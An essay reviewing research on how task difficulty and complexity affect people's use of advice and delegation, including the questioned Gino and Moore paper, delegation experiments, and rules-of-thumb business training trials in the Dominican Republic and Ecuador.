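In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006, published in a journal in 2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported that people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to ask for it. LeCompte explains on the investment website CXO Advisory that the advisers were other participants who generally knew no more than the person they were advising, so the best strategy was to average the two estimates.

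It would be unwise to rely on this result. Many Co-Authors' page on *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* records where the paper's data came from. In a statement there, last updated in November 2024, Moore says he believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for both studies. He never had the raw data and can't reproduce the published results. He also links to a replication that failed to confirm them, and says he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

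Other evidence supports the idea that people rely more on advice when a task is harder. In a 2018 experiment, Wang and Du blurred the images in a perception task, and people took more advice (cited in Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues, 2025, *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*). When people guess the size of a crowd in a photograph, they put about 0.15 more weight on advice for hard pictures than for easy ones. The advice in that case was the correct answer, so people were right to rely on it more. Neither result shows that people give advice too much weight when a task is hard.

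People also respond to where advice comes from. In the crowd-guessing task, they put more weight on a number when the screen attributed it to an algorithm rather than to the average guess of 5,000 people, and the gap was about four percentage points wider for hard pictures. Another talk at the symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented also reported that people favoured advice from algorithms.

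### Saving effort or doubting oneself

People might rely on advice on a hard task to save effort or because they doubt their own answer. *Seeking advice* describes an explanation based on doubt. A person knows the reasons for her own estimate but not for the adviser's, so hers seems better supported. On a hard task she has fewer good reasons for her estimate, so the difference in support seems smaller.

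Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already have an opinion give too little weight to other people's opinions, and that this reduces their accuracy even more when several other opinions are available. People who had no opinion of their own made better use of others' estimates but felt less confident about the result.

Phillips and colleagues asked 177 people to estimate the ages of 24 faces and to rate how trustworthy they looked. The advice was the average answer from an earlier group, but participants didn't know that. For both kinds of estimate, people who found the task harder put more weight on the advice. Participants' confidence, however, was unrelated to how much weight they put on it.

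If people took advice because they doubted themselves, we would expect less confident people to take more of it. But participants rated their confidence only once per task, after seeing all the advice, which may have changed how confident they felt.

People didn't always take more advice on harder judgments, either. Participants thought trustworthiness was harder to judge than age, but gave advice a weight of only 0.39 for trustworthiness, compared with 0.54 for age. Perhaps they saw less reason to defer on an impression that has no right answer. An earlier meta-analysis found more advice-taking for subjective estimates than for objective ones, but most of its studies used only one kind of estimate.

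The standard experiment is badly suited to testing whether people use advice to save effort, because participants must make their own estimate, and so do most of the work, before they see the advice. An experimenter could instead show some participants the advice first and see whether they spend less time on the problem.

Another approach is to make a task more uncertain without adding work, or the reverse. Blurring a photograph makes the answer less certain but adds little work, so Wang and Du's result probably has more to do with doubt than effort. A long list of easy sums would add work but little uncertainty, especially for someone with a calculator. If people took more advice on the long list, they would probably be doing so to save effort.

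### Paying someone else to choose

People can save more effort by handing over a decision before they work on it. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, gave 589 people in the UK this option at three levels of complexity. At each level, participants first made four decisions themselves. For a fifth decision, they could pay to use the choice of one of five previous participants. The fee was 10p for some people and £1 for others, and average earnings were about £7.

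| Task | What the investor had to choose | Share who delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails | About 50% |
| Simple | One of six gambles on a coin toss | About 50% |
| Complex | How to divide 100 units among six such gambles | About 60% |

About half of the participants were willing to pay for someone else to choose between heads and tails. This choice takes almost no effort and no skill, so effort and self-doubt are poor explanations. Freer and colleagues attribute the delegation to "blame shifting", a term they use broadly to include any wish to avoid deciding for oneself. But they didn't measure blame directly, and some people may have assumed that the previous participants' ratings were provided for a reason. Delegation was less common in two earlier experiments they cite, at 35 percent in one and 17 to 38 percent in the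 other.

The best evidence that complexity makes people delegate is that delegation rose by 11 percentage points in the complex task. Some of this rise may be because participants had to move six sliders instead of clicking a button, which is tedious but takes little thought. The rise is also consistent with people delegating either to save effort or because they doubted their own choices. Participants who made worse choices were no more likely to delegate, which is slight evidence against self-doubt, unless they didn't know how badly they were choosing.

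Delegating the complex task rarely made financial sense. Mistakes in it cost the median participant about 8p, a little less than the lower delegation fee of 10p, and nobody's mistakes cost as much as the higher fee of £1. But raising the fee from 10p to £1 reduced delegation across all tasks by only about four percentage points, which could be due to chance. The fee had a clearer effect, of about 14 points, on people who couldn't see what the previous participants had earned. Those earnings depended mostly on luck. Yet when participants could see everything, about 30 percent of those who delegated chose the person who had earned the most, even though that person's decisions were rated low in quality.

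Freer and colleagues classify the choices of 57 percent of participants as consistent, which means roughly that anyone who delegated an easier task also delegated every harder one. Of this group, about 30 percent delegated the trivial task, 56 percent the simple one and 81 percent the complex one.

This apparently much stronger effect of complexity comes mostly from how the researchers selected the group. Suppose everyone had decided at random, with a 50 percent chance of delegating each of the trivial and simple tasks and a 60 percent chance of delegating the complex one. Then 55 percent would have counted as consistent, and their delegation rates would have been 27, 55 and 82 percent.

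### Descriptions that grow with the task

In these experiments the advice was easy to use because it was either a number or someone else's choice. Outside the laboratory, a harder problem often needs a longer explanation. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, studied what happens when the problem becomes harder and the explanation becomes longer at the same time.

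In the first of three experiments, 100 people chose repeatedly from four decks of cards, some better than others. Everyone saw how many points each card won or lost. Half also saw a full description of each deck's possible results and how likely each was. In the third experiment, the researchers varied the number of options and the number of possible results for each.

Descriptions made little difference in simple tasks, because people learned quickly from the results of their choices. In more complex tasks, learning from results was slower, and descriptions helped people find the options they preferred. But when a task was too complex to describe concisely, descriptions again had less influence. Descriptions can grow quickly as tasks add options and results. A full description of two options with two possible results each contains eight numbers (four payoffs and four probabilities), while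 a description of ten options with ten results each would contain 200.

These results don't isolate the effect of a harder description, because the tasks changed along with the descriptions. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to isolating it. Lejarraga and Gonzalez made descriptions harder to process by using more complex notation, without changing the task, and people relied more on their own experience. The harder descriptions gave the same information, so inaccuracy can't explain why people relied on them less.

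But these participants received a description of the odds rather than a recommendation, and they could also learn the odds by trying the options. Their situation differs from that of a patient with a rash, who can't safely test her doctor's advice by ignoring it.

### Rules of thumb for small businesses

*Keeping It Simple* (Drexler, Fischer and Schoar, 2014) compares simple and complex advice in a field trial with 1,193 clients of a bank in the Dominican Republic. Most ran very small businesses, such as shops and beauty salons, and 90 percent were women. The researchers randomly offered each client a standard accounting course, a course in rules of thumb, or no training.

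Both courses met once a week for three hours and began with the same three classes on saving, spending and debt. The accounting course then had three classes on recording income and expenses and calculating profits. The other course had two classes on simpler methods, such as keeping business and personal money in separate drawers and leaving an IOU whenever they moved money between them. At the end of the month, participants could work out their profit by counting the money in the business drawer.

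The table shows what people reported at least a year later. Effects are in percentage points, relative to people who had no training.

| | No training | Accounting | Rules of thumb | Chance of so large a gap if the courses worked equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept business and personal cash apart | 71% | 0 | +8 | 1% |
| Kept accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 | 10% |
| Kept separate accounts for business and home | 50% | +3 | +12 | 10% |
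| Calculated revenue formally | 72% | +2 | +6 | 24% |
| Made a reporting error | 50% | −4 | −9 | 16% |

A reporting error was an impossible answer, such as higher sales in a bad week than in a good one. This measure is a useful check because people can claim to keep records just to please the interviewer, but consistent figures are harder to fake.

The rules-of-thumb course did better than the accounting course on every line, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among people who had neither finished high school nor received any financial training. In this group, the rules-of-thumb course reduced the share who made an error by 10 percentage points, while the accounting course raised it by 2, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The two courses had similar effects among people with more education or training.

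These figures include people who never attended, since only 43 percent of those offered the rules of thumb and 46 percent of those offered accounting came to any class. If the offer made no difference to people who stayed away, the rules of thumb raised the share of attenders who kept their cash separate by about 19 points. Attendance was similar for both courses, so the simpler one must have done better because of what people learned from it rather than because more people came.

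Sales are harder to interpret. People offered the rules of thumb reported about RD$980 more in sales in a bad week than those with no training. But they had reported lower sales before the course, and the effect is statistically significant only after adjusting for this difference. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as a bad week. Some of the gain may have been sales taken from competitors, since businesses reported lower revenue when more nearby businesses of the same kind had been offered training.

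The trial wasn't a pure test of simplicity, because the courses taught different things. Counting the drawer is easier than accounting but less accurate. For example, it misses sales made on credit. The rules of thumb also concentrated on separating money, which two lines in the table measure. But the rules-of-thumb group did at least as well as the accounting group on keeping records, which was the accounting course's subject. Drexler and colleagues also sent trainers to some people's workplaces to go over the material again. This didn't clearly help in either group, which is weak evidence that the accounting course's problem wasn't a lack of practice.

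*Less is More* (Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero, 2019) reports a similar trial in Ecuador with more men. A single four-hour session on rules of thumb raised sales by 7.3 percent and profits by 8.2 percent compared with no training. The traditional course had no significant effect on either. The simpler session had larger effects on people who remembered fewer digits in a memory test, as we would expect if people with less working memory find complex instructions harder to follow.

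But the courses differed in more than simplicity. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Experimental Evidence on Heuristic-Based Business Training* describes a 30-day challenge that came with the rules of thumb, with stickers for putting them into practice and a chance to win a cash register. Bank officers also checked on people's progress. The challenge and the check-ins could have made people more likely to follow the advice, however complex it was.

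Simple rules may need that sort of support to raise earnings. In *Heuristics on Call*, Cole, Joshi and Schoar (2024) tested business training delivered by mobile phone in India and the Philippines. The training improved business practices by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations. They found no evidence of an effect on sales or profits, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

### Equally accurate advice

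None of these trials varied the complexity of the advice while holding its accuracy fixed, so it is hard to know whether people followed the simple advice because it was simple, because it suited their businesses better, or because someone encouraged them.

When an adviser gives a range as well as a single number, people have more to think about, but they also learn how sure the adviser is. According to Gaertig and Simmons (2023), earlier findings are mixed on whether a range makes people more or less likely to follow advice.

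Patients with simple and complex treatments also differ in other ways. Someone who has to take several medicines at different times of day is often sicker than someone who takes one, and may be more frightened of missing a dose or more tired of taking medicine. To isolate the effect of complexity, a researcher would have to assign patients at random to different schedules for the same medicine, and check that the schedules worked equally well when patients followed them.

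A laboratory test would be easier to run. An adviser could tell some people "choose box A" and others "choose A if the light is green, otherwise B". Each piece of advice would be right 70 percent of the time, and the experimenter would tell everyone so, because people might otherwise take the condition as a sign that the adviser was expert or unsure. The light could be a shade between green and blue, so that reading it took care. If people followed the conditional advice less often than the simple advice, the experimenter could have a computer read the light for half of them. Those who had been misreading the light would then follow the advice, while those who didn't trust the advice would still ignore it.
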